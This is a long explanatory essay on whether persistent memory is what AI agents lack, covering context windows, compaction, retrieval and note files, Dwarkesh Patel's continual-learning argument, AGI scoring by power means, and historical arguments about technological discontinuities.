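# Is persistent long-term memory the missing piece for capable AI agents?

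## What an AI agent remembers and what it loses

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as searching a mailbox or running code, reads the result, and chooses again until the work is done. Persistent memory is information stored from one run that can affect later runs. Most agents have little of it unless a developer adds it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual design as one in which the agent receives a task, works through it, returns an answer, and discards whatever it observed. Some people who follow the field think this lack of memory is the main thing that keeps capable models from doing whole jobs.

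### Sessions, weights and the context window

Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an agent as a language model plus three other parts: a harness (the software loop that calls the model and passes on its requests to use tools), a sandbox where the agent runs code and edits files, and a log of every event. The harness does much of what looks from outside like remembering. A session is one continuous run of the agent, and it starts with the model's weights and whatever text the harness supplies. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

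A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, many billions of them in a large model. During training, a computer shows the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The model's general knowledge and skills build up in the weights as a by-product. The adjustments normally stop once the developer releases the model. When the model answers a question, it uses the weights to predict the next piece of text without changing them. A user's correction therefore changes only the text the model reads next.

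Providers have a practical reason to keep things this way. They run one set of weights for many customers at once, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on models that learn after release, points out that giving each user separate weights would lose the efficiency of serving those customers in batches.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own response as part of the window and compares it to working memory. The current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's user lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The window holds everything specific to the current task, including the instructions, the conversation so far, the files the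 agent has opened, and the results its tools returned. A conversation continues from one turn to the next because the application sends the whole window to the model again each time.

A model can learn a lot from its context window. A few examples of an unfamiliar notation, or of one company's coding conventions, are often enough for it to follow them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* centers on the observation that what a model learns in the window does not reach its weights. This kind of learning therefore ends with the session. Developers work around this by storing information elsewhere and copying it into a later window or, more rarely, by training the model again.

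| Where information sits | What it holds | How long it lasts | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from training | General knowledge and skills | Until the developer replaces the model | No lookup; the weights shape every prediction |
| Context window | The current conversation, files and tool results | Until the session ends or a summary replaces it | Directly, on every turn |
| Outside store with retrieval | Documents, past conversations, extracted facts | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Only the passages that a search copies into the window |
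| Notes loaded at the start | A short file of rules, preferences and facts | Until someone edits it | The harness inserts the text before the first message |
| Weights updated after release | Facts or habits from newer data | Until further training overwrites them | No lookup, as with the original weights |

### An invoice on Monday and another on Tuesday

Suppose an agent does the billing for a small firm. On Monday it sends an invoice to a client, who rejects it because it has no order number. The agent finds the number in an old email, adds it, and resends the invoice. On Tuesday the firm starts a new session and asks for another invoice to the same client.

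An agent with only its weights starts Tuesday with the same information it had at the start of Monday. It learned in training that many companies want an order number, so it may ask about one, but it has no information on this client. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which a simulated user mentions a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund amount, and a later session needs it. In the pilot study, agents without memory completed none of these later tasks, but they completed 83 to 100 percent of the tasks that needed nothing from earlier sessions. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model available to the researchers, also scored zero in a smaller check.

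The result was zero because the researchers had closed every other route to the fact. In a real office, some routes usually stay open. The rejection is still in the mailbox on Tuesday, and an agent that searches for the client's name will find it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, also reports that an agent without a memory store pieced one together from transcripts the harness had left on disk.

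The firm could also leave Monday's session open, so that the rule about order numbers stays in the context window. This works until the window fills up and has to be compacted. As Anthropic describes it, the application notices that the window is nearly full, holds back the user's next message, and asks the model for a summary of the history. It then replaces the history with the summary and sends the held message. Tuesday's invoice will now carry an order number only if the summary includes that client's rule. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, the summaries dropped every planted fact at the first compaction, even when the facts were in the window as the model wrote the summary. The evaluation was small, and the rate may well be different elsewhere. But the difficulty is general. Anthropic's engineers note that it is hard to tell in advance which tokens later turns will need, and what compaction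 removes can be recovered only if the harness has stored it.

An outside store keeps the rule after the session ends. On Monday the harness saves the exchange, or a line extracted from it, in a database. On Tuesday it searches the database and copies what it finds into the window, which is called retrieval. The common method turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new request, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. A request to invoice this client resembles a note about this client's invoices, so the search will probably find the note. In another version, the agent does the searching. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that it can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. If the agent saves the rule in a file on Monday, it has to open that file on Tuesday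 to use the rule.

Notes loaded at the start of a session remove that step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads instructions written by the user and notes it has written for itself. The agent's notes have an index file, and Anthropic's documentation says that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, load automatically. Longer notes go into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them. If the billing agent worked the same way, a line about order numbers near the top of the index would be in the window before Tuesday's first message. If the line were number 230, the agent would see it only if it opened the file. Even when a note loads, the model may not follow it, because Anthropic warns that notes are context, not enforced configuration. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a separate program. The firm could add a check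 to its billing software that blocks any invoice to this client without an order number.

Finally, someone could train the model further on Monday's records, so that Tuesday's version produced the order number without a note. Ordinary agents do not work this way. Further training is also poorly suited to learning from a single rejected email. In *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods of storing information and judged that none of those that change a model's weights could learn reliably from a single exposure.

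Stores and note files grow, and after a few months the firm may have forty notes about clients, some of which repeat or contradict each other. Consolidation is the tidying of stored memories between sessions: merging, correcting, deleting. In May 2026 Anthropic released a preview of one such process under the name "dreaming". It runs on a schedule, reviews past sessions and stored memories, and looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Four rejected invoices from four clients might become one note to ask every new client about order numbers, which is more useful than any of the four. It might also lose the name of the one client who insists. Ding and colleagues warn that a shortened record can lack exactly the identifier or date that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. (Pink and colleagues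 use "consolidation" in another sense, closer to neuroscience, for moving memories from an outside store into the weights.)

### Storing a fact, applying it, and getting better at the work

People often say that an agent "has memory" when they have checked only that it can repeat a fact, not that it uses the fact when a task calls for it. Suppose an agent has been told that a client requires an order number on its bills, and is later asked to choose a new layout for the firm's bills. The request does not mention the client, and one of the layouts has no space for an order number. The agent might choose that layout even if it could correctly state the client's requirement when asked.

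Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, measured this gap with 125 tasks. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many sessions later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither text mentions this, so a search based on resemblance has nothing to match. When asked directly about the stored facts, the six memory systems recalled up to 100 percent of them. On the indirect requests, they applied the right fact at most 14.4 percent of the time. The same model reached 84 percent when the researchers placed the fact in its context window, and 68.8 percent with a plain file of notes that was always in view. So the model could usually make the connection when it had the fact, and the memory systems failed mostly at supplying it. The tasks were deliberately hard, though. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidates because the fact looked too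 much like the request, and they would have discarded the ordinary invoice request for the same reason.

A fact can also reach the context window without affecting what the agent does. Mishra and Mishra studied tasks in which a user had revised a fact between sessions, as when a client changes its billing rules. The search retrieved the current value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Often the window also contained the old value, with nothing to show which was current. The true number is probably a little higher than 30, because the scoring software missed some cases in which the agent had reformatted the value. Agents that must decide for themselves whether to consult a memory store may not retrieve the fact at all. The coding agents in *Delivery, Not Storage* almost never consulted the store, while facts that the harness inserted at the relevant moment reached them every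 time.

Continual learning means getting better at the work through experience after release, which is different from remembering facts. A billing agent with a perfect note about order numbers will satisfy the client but may be no better at billing. After six months in the job, a human clerk writes clearer invoices, notices sooner when a dispute is coming, and makes fewer mistakes with new clients. Testing an agent for this kind of improvement requires measuring its performance on new tasks over time, because asking what it remembers doesn't show whether it has improved.

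An agent needs some kind of memory to improve from experience, but whether written memory is enough is an open question. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes factual memory, which retains knowledge, from experiential memory, which builds capability. Both can take the form of text. An agent can write down a procedure as easily as a fact, and Ding and colleagues count this as a real way to adapt without changing the model's weights. But a written procedure differs from a practised skill. In the account of human memory that Pink and colleagues draw on, skills last a long time, take more than one exposure to learn, and are not open to explicit reasoning by the person who has them. A note, by contrast, can be written after a single event and read by anyone. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises a more speculative doubt, that text in the context window probably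 lets a model recombine abilities it already has, while changes to the weights could give it new ones.

### The comparison with amnesia

The same essay compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their older memories but cannot form new ones. The best-known case is the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. According to *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, he still recalled events from before the operation and could hold something in mind for a few seconds, but he formed no new long-term memories of facts or events. In the comparison, a model's weights correspond to the old memories, its context window to the few seconds, and its note file to the diary that many such patients keep. Anthropic makes a similar comparison to the film *Memento*, whose hero relies on his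 notes.

The comparison between AI agents and people with amnesia fails first on skill. The psychologist Brenda Milner had the amnesic patient H.M. trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. An agent with fixed weights and no notes does not improve from one session to the next. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time, so his performance also depended on knowledge. But instructions given on all three days would not explain why he did better on the third than on the first. People with amnesia can sometimes learn new facts as well. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes training that taught patients the meaning of computer terms by minimizing their chances to make errors.

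In other respects the agent is much better off than H.M. Its context window holds hundreds of pages, while he could hold new information for only seconds. The agent also needs no training to work from notes. *Intensive Inpatient Neurorehabilitation Achieves Sustained Real-World Benefits in Severe Alcohol-Related Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome*, a case report, describes a man with severe memory loss whose therapists had to teach him to rely on calendars and checklists gradually, sometimes in tiny steps. An agent's harness puts the notes in the window before work starts, and it can give the same notes to a thousand sessions at once.

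Unlike amnesia, which is an injury, the reset is partly a convenience. Ding and colleagues observe that when nothing carries over, a designer can judge an agent's safety one task at a time, because no stale or malicious record from an earlier task can influence the current one. The billing agent loses that protection when it keeps notes between tasks. If the client drops its rule in the spring, the note will still list an order number as required until someone changes it.

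## The argument that memory is the missing piece

The billing agent of the last section would be worth having even if it forgot everything overnight. The missing-piece argument makes a larger claim, that forgetting is the main reason able models do not yet do whole jobs, and that their value will leap when they stop. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Models are already good enough at most of the separate skills that office work needs, such as reading, writing and using software.
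2. Most jobs also need someone who learns the work by doing it, and a model that starts afresh each session cannot.
3. Longer prompts, notes and summaries do not make up for this.
4. Nothing else of similar importance is missing.
5. Therefore, once models can learn on the job, their value will jump well above its earlier trend.

The argument that memory is the missing piece depends on nothing else being missing, but hardly anyone says so outright. If models lack two necessary abilities, supplying one of them may change little. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states the condition explicitly, claiming that the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, may be shorter than expected if no other major obstacle emerges.

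### Patel's transcripts and the saxophone

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce the show. He asked models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick clips for posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions and try again.

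He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, so nobody learns to play, however good the notes become.

The analogy is more convincing for playing the saxophone than for editing transcripts. Playing an instrument is a bodily skill, like the mirror drawing that H.M. improved at without remembering doing it, and nobody learns such skills from text. Editing is only partly like this. A note can record the rule to cut false starts and keep jokes, but it probably can't convey a sense of when a sentence has become too smooth. Patel accepts part of this, since he expects written summaries to work better in software engineering, where so much of the knowledge is already text. Even there, he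 found that Claude Code would often undo an optimization they had worked out together, because the reason for it was lost in compaction.

Patel's essay-writing sessions are better evidence. The model's first few paragraphs would be bad, so he would rewrite them and show it the result. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but the next session began with bad paragraphs again. So the model lacked a way to keep his style once it had learned it. Patel does not say whether he tried loading the old rewritten paragraphs into a new session, the obvious test of how much a simple store could recover.

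Patel's term is continual learning, which requires more than memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now mostly treats continual learning as managing what goes into the context window, which is partly why the two ideas are easily confused. The missing-piece argument is stronger when it is about learning, but the memory version is easier to test because companies have released memory features.

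Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him on the podcast to expect the automation of white-collar tasks within five years even in that case. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel as well as a human editor would. Once that happens, he expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", partly because copies of a model could pool what they learn in a way people mostly can't, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

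He does not expect continual learning to arrive all at once. AI companies have good reason to release innovations early, so he predicts "a broken early version" first and plenty of warning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares continual learning to the ability to learn from examples in the context window, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and developers are still improving. Human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years after the first release described as continual learning, and he expects competitors to copy that release quickly.

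The December essay also has his best example of why training a model in advance is not enough. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. That is possible, but each lab prepares its slides differently, and building a separate training pipeline for every small task in every lab would not be worthwhile, whereas a human assistant learns each task from a few remarks.

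But Patel thinks other things are missing too. By 2030 he expects great progress on continual learning and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, yet he also expects to be saying that models still need "X, Y, and Z". In his June essay he already doubted that an agent could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish before 2028, for two reasons unrelated to memory: developers had little data for training models to operate a computer, and long tasks give feedback slowly.

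Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to evidence against this view. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert replies that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is on. He thinks it will eventually come as a new type of AI, not as an upgrade to language models. If he is right, nobody will be able to test the argument directly by adding continual learning to today's models and keeping everything else the same.

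### Hiring someone with amnesia

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, compares an agent without long-term memory to a worker who has plenty of knowledge and skill but cannot learn anything new. The worker could do simple office tasks from written instructions, but nearly every task has subtleties. Even data entry goes better when the clerk has learned to recognize common errors. An ordinary clerk needs to be told only once that two fields tend to get reversed. For the worker with amnesia, somebody has to add that to the instructions, along with every similar case that comes up later, so the instructions keep getting longer. Herd reports that developers who build agents this way find it as maddening as an employer would. An agent that solves a hard problem without storing the answer also has to repeat the same reasoning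 next time, which uses more computation and may not succeed.

Noosphere89, a commenter on Herd's essay, wrote that memory is "probably the only blocker" to AI that could replace a remote worker. Herd was more cautious. He surveyed agent projects in April 2025 and concluded that the main obstacle was incompetence, since agents could do little of use unless somebody had designed or trained them for the specific task. He expected memory to improve gradually alongside their other abilities, though he thought a sudden "unblocking" was possible. Agents have become much more competent since then, so his objection has lost some of its force, and memory should now matter more than it did.

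Herd also suggests why agents can do well on tests but poorly in jobs. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Herd suspects that these tasks need little memory. If so, agents could keep completing longer test tasks while remaining poor at work that depends on what happened last month.

Pink and colleagues, whose title calls episodic memory "the missing piece", claim less than the title suggests. Episodic memory is memory for particular events. They list five properties: it lasts, one can reason about it explicitly, it forms after a single exposure, it is specific to one occasion, and it keeps the circumstances (when, where and why). A note that a client wants order numbers has the first few properties. An episodic record would add that the client began asking in March because it had changed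 its accounting software. The agent needs that reason to guess whether the rule still holds after the next change of software. Pink and colleagues find that each existing method lacks at least one of the five properties. The context window has all of them except permanence, and ordinary retrieval usually loses the circumstances.

Pink and colleagues consider whether much larger context windows or better-organized memory stores will be enough. They argue that a developer relying on a window has to know in advance how far back the agent will ever need to look, and pay for all of it. A store that only grows becomes expensive and eventually has to forget. Their example of a job that needs more is helping to maintain Linux, an operating system with decades of history and over 40 million lines of code. This is a reasonable case that agents working for years will need something better. But it rests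 on a reading of published methods. They report no experiment in which an agent with all five properties outperformed one with four, and they don't predict a jump in capability.

### A score of zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues put numbers to the argument in October 2025 with *A Definition of AGI*. They scored models on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent, with 100 percent set as the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the same as GPT-4 two years before. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" and compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power.

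In the memory tests, the tester teaches the model something in one session and checks on it in another, after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience. For example, a user might mention a preference for the Oxford comma, and a week later the grader checks whether the model uses it without a reminder. Or the user mentions a new weight and later asks for a body mass index. The rules require the tester to switch off outside tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard retrieval and very long context windows as "capability contortions", ways of using one strength to hide a weakness. The zero therefore describes the model without outside tools, and an agent that kept a notes file could follow the comma preference consistently and still score zero on these tests.

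The scores are also old, since as of August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had published them only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the gap has persisted since those models. The consultancy Forrester wrote in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learns during a run but "the learning dies with the run".

Storage was the only one of the ten abilities on which GPT-5 scored zero, but how well this supports the idea of a single missing piece depends on how the abilities are grouped. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning and on avoiding made-up facts. Those zeros don't appear in the summary because each belongs to a larger ability in which GPT-5 earned points elsewhere. If Hendrycks and colleagues had listed them separately, the table would have shown several missing pieces.

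### How the averaging decides when a jump comes

There is a mismatch between the engine comparison and the score. In a plain average, a zero for memory costs ten points and no more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory, and replaces the plain average with a family of power means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean with exponent p is

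M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, where the formula above breaks down, its limit is the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

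Score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

By this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58 percent (Fourati's figure for the plain average, one point above the original) to 24, and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7. Fourati then raises GPT-5's memory score alone from 0 to 30. The plain average gains three points, while applying the formula raises the new measure from 24 to roughly 55. This result shows only how the formula behaves, because nobody built a model with better memory to get it.

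Suppose a model scores 0.6 on nine abilities, and its memory score rises from 0 to 0.6.

| Memory score | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the total is a plain average of the abilities, memory adds 0.06 in all, so there is no jump. If it is a geometric mean, very crude memory raises the total from 0 to about 0.47 and good memory adds only another 0.13, so the jump would come with Patel's broken early version. If the weakest ability sets the total, crude memory adds 0.05 and good memory adds the other 0.55. Even then, the total rises only as fast as memory does. Ten years of steady improvement in memory would bring ten years of steady improvement overall, faster than before but with no jump unless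 memory itself improved suddenly.

The geometric mean jumps early because it takes a root. Suppose a job has ten parts, each score is the chance of getting one part right, and a mistake in any part ruins the job. If the chances are independent, the agent's chance of finishing the job is the product of the ten scores. That is about 1 in 2,000 with crude memory, scored at 0.05, and about 1 in 165 with memory at 0.6. Crude memory therefore supplies about a twelfth of the gain from raising the memory score from 0 to 0.6. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the same product, and on that scale crude memory supplies more than three-quarters of the gain. Both scales rank any two models in the same order, but most of the gain comes later on the product scale.

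So these are choices about scoring. Nobody has fitted the exponent p to wages, sales or finished jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation. Fourati notes that 24 percent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. That is weak support, since some value of p will produce almost any total. Part of the result also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10.

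The weights are just as open to dispute. Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights are wrong because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence. Yet his illustrative weights, based mostly on human test results, give memory storage 7 percent, down from 10 percent under equal weights. Human data are a poor guide here because almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so the results give little evidence of what happens to the other abilities when memory is at zero.

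### Why valuable gaps rarely produce jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, examined this style of reasoning before language models could act as agents. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers about a dozen reasons to expect a sudden leap, two of which apply closely to memory.

The "uneven skills" argument is that a machine can replace a person at a task only when it has a minimum level of every ability the task requires. By the time its worst ability reaches that level, the others may be far beyond it. Self-driving cars that are safe enough for all roads, for example, might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly once these cars become common. If memory is the worst ability, this becomes the missing-piece argument, in which the first AI that can hold down a job will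 already read and write far faster than any human colleague.

AI Impacts answers that a new technology rarely has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. Similarly, a bookkeeper who knows the clients can add the order numbers herself after the agent drafts the invoices, so the firm already gets most of the benefit of the agent's speed. When the agent starts remembering order numbers, the firm saves the minutes she spent adding them, which is useful but worth far less than a whole bookkeeper.

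AI Impacts concedes that the reply has a limit. A computer may react faster than a driver, but the driver can't use that speed while still steering. Similarly, a bookkeeper can remind one agent of what it needs to know, but she can't do this for a thousand sessions running overnight, and typed reminders can't convey a practiced feel for the work. Persistent memory could still bring a jump in performance on work of these kinds.

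The other argument concerns "payoff thresholds", where steady technical progress brings a sudden payoff, as when gradually improving boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build one. Bullet speed might then leap, but the gun would cost far more as well as being far more useful, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as theory and offers nuclear weapons as its one supporting case, since they brought a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness.

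If companies believe memory would let AI do whole jobs, this incentive will lead them to work on it early and sell each partial success. Patel's forecast of a broken early version rests on the same incentive, but it is hard to reconcile with the huge discontinuity he also forecasts. Both can be right only if early versions are worth little and a late improvement is worth a great deal. That could happen, because funding does not reliably produce new ideas, and in June 2025 Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. The gun example also assumes that each better gun costs more to make. Software is cheap to copy, so customers could get most of the benefit of a sudden gain if companies compete.

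The historical record supports the skeptics in any case. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about 4 technologies in 50 would show a large and clear leap, and its author suspects the true figure is lower.

### What would count for and against it

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the trend before it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each advance into years of progress at the previous rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and calls them large at a hundred. The method requires at least two earlier data points and distinguishes clear breaks in a steady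 trend from noise in a messy one.

Agents have too short a history for thresholds like these, but the method also works on a scale of months. Suppose the billing agent completed 40 percent of invoices without help three months ago and had been gaining 2 points a month. If it now completes 70 percent, it has made fifteen months of progress at the old rate in three months, a jump of twelve months.

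AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero, because the first unit of anything is an infinite improvement. An agent that could recall nothing from last week and now recalls something has improved infinitely by that measure, but this doesn't show how valuable memory is. Memory has to be judged on a measure where agents without it already scored above zero, such as the share of whole jobs they finish, the hours of supervision they need, or what customers pay for them. Patel favors revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he reasons that companies would spend trillions on models that could do the same work.

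The prediction would gain support if such a measure rose above its earlier trend soon after agents got good memory, and if the same model did much better with memory on than off. Without the on-off comparison, a new model released in the same month could explain the whole gain. The gain should also grow with time on the job, since an agent that learns should be better in its sixth month than in its first. It should be largest in work that depends on local knowledge, like the biologist's slides, and small in work that a stranger could do from a good description.

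If memory improved a great deal but these measures stayed on their old trends, that would count against the argument. So would agents taking over whole jobs while their memory was still poor, because poor memory would then not have been what was holding them back. Patel half expects a third unfavorable result, in which agents gain long-term memory and it helps, but they then run into another obstacle.

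Disappointing results from crude memory are harder to interpret. They rule out the version of the argument in which the first small amount of memory brings most of the gain. But anyone who thinks an agent's weakest ability determines its overall capability can reply that the memory is not good enough yet, and can keep saying so indefinitely unless they set a standard beforehand. Patel's AI video editor would provide a suitable standard. After six months on the job, it should know his channel and audience as well as a human editor hired on the same day.

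## Retrieval from stored notes and past conversations

Retrieval is the oldest common remedy for forgetting in agents and the one researchers have measured most, so it is a good place to start examining whether memory is the missing piece. Saving a record of past work is easy, and the main difficulty is choosing which passages to copy into the context window.

### From a thousand pieces to sixteen

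Suppose the harness has saved four months of the billing agent's conversations, and the owner asks for an invoice to a client called Harlow. *Mnemon* (Wang, 2026) describes a memory system that would handle this request as follows.

When the system saves a conversation, it cuts the text into pieces of up to about 600 characters and puts the date at the top of each. A history of 106,000 tokens gives roughly a thousand pieces. Large pieces mix several subjects, while small ones lose the context needed to understand a remark like "put it on all of them". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *LongMemEval* that one message and its reply made a better unit than a whole session.

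The numbers that represent each piece's meaning come from an embedding model, a small neural network trained to give similar texts similar numbers. They form a vector, usually several hundred numbers long, and the usual measure of how close a request is to a piece is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a request q and a piece d it is

similarity(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

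where |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to exact strings, since order number 4471 looks much like order number 4417 to an embedding model. Mnemon therefore runs an ordinary keyword search as well and merges the two rankings. A piece that ranks r₁ by meaning and r₂ by keywords scores

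1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂)

With k at its usual value of 60, a piece ranked 4th in one search and 1st in the other scores 0.032, and a piece ranked 2nd and 30th scores 0.027. The formula gives higher scores to pieces that rank fairly well in both searches. Mnemon also has a language model write a few extra queries in words an old note might have used, because the owner's request may contain none of them.

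Another model compares the best 48 pieces with the request and selects the ones the reply needs. At most sixteen go into the context window. In Wang's tests, these and the rest of the memory's output came to about 3,800 tokens per question. The model that writes Harlow's invoice receives nothing else from the four months, so if the remark about order numbers ranked seventeenth, the invoice will have no order number.

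### Auto-GPT had a vector store in 2023

Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, was an early agent with a simple version of this. It had GPT-4 break a goal into steps, carry them out and choose the next ones, and it could save the results in a vector database. On long tasks, users often saw it repeat searches, invent new subtasks and run up bills without finishing. Observers blamed this partly on memory, because earlier steps soon fell out of GPT-4's small context window and searching the database did not reliably bring them back. They also blamed GPT-4's weak planning and its failure to notice its own mistakes. Later that year the developers dropped support for outside vector databases, since a single run seldom produced enough text to need one.

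Giving GPT-4 a memory store therefore did not produce a jump in capability. This counts against the idea that the first small amount of memory brings most of the gain, but only weakly, because GPT-4 may have been too poor an agent for any memory to help. Herd came to much the same conclusion about the agents of 2025.

### Extracted facts, dates and graphs

Many later systems have a language model rewrite conversations as separate facts before storing them. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model replaces pronouns with names and "next month" with a date, then attaches the people involved, the topic, the period and a link to the original words. "She wants it on all of them from next month" might become "Harlow requires an order number on every invoice from April 2026". A search can find the rewritten sentence, which makes sense without the rest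 of the conversation. Dates can also narrow the search. When Wu and colleagues used the time expressions in questions about time to do this, the search found 7 to 11 percent more of the relevant material.

Other systems, such as Zep, store facts as a graph, with people and things as points and dated relations as the lines between them. An agent can follow the lines from Harlow to its bookkeeper to her phone number, even if no single passage mentions all three. When a relation ends, the system can record the end date and keep the line to answer questions about the past.

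An agent also needs a way to decide what to store. MemGPT (2023), which its developers now call Letta, treats the context window like a computer's main memory and the outside store like its disk, and lets the model move text between them by calling functions. Memory-R1 (2025) trains a model to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing for each new piece of information, and rewards the choices that lead to correct answers later. A model without this training can easily make the wrong choice. For example, if a user who has a dog adopts another, the model may treat the news as a correction and delete the entry about the first dog.

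Rewriting has a cost, which Wang states with an inequality from information theory:

I(Y; M, φ(H)) ≤ I(Y; M, H)

Here H is the full history, φ(H) is any set of notes made from it before the question arrives, M is the current conversation, and Y is what the reply should convey. I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Notes can't reveal more about the right reply than the record they came from, and they may reveal less. Wang grants that raw records aren't sufficient on their own, since a system still has to find the few that fit in the context window.

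Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, checked stored notes against the script behind a set of synthetic conversations. Even the better of two note-writing methods lost or distorted about 15 percent of the facts. Questions that depended on a badly written note failed 24 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the note was well written. The same model graded the notes and the answers, so the true link between note quality and failure may be weaker.

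### The main tests and their scores

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced the most widely used test, LoCoMo, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. It uses long chats between two simulated people, each played by a language model given a short persona and a timeline of life events. Human annotators correct the chats. The questions can require one fact or several, and some involve dates or general knowledge. The test also includes adversarial questions meant to trick the model into making up an answer, but recent work usually leaves these out.

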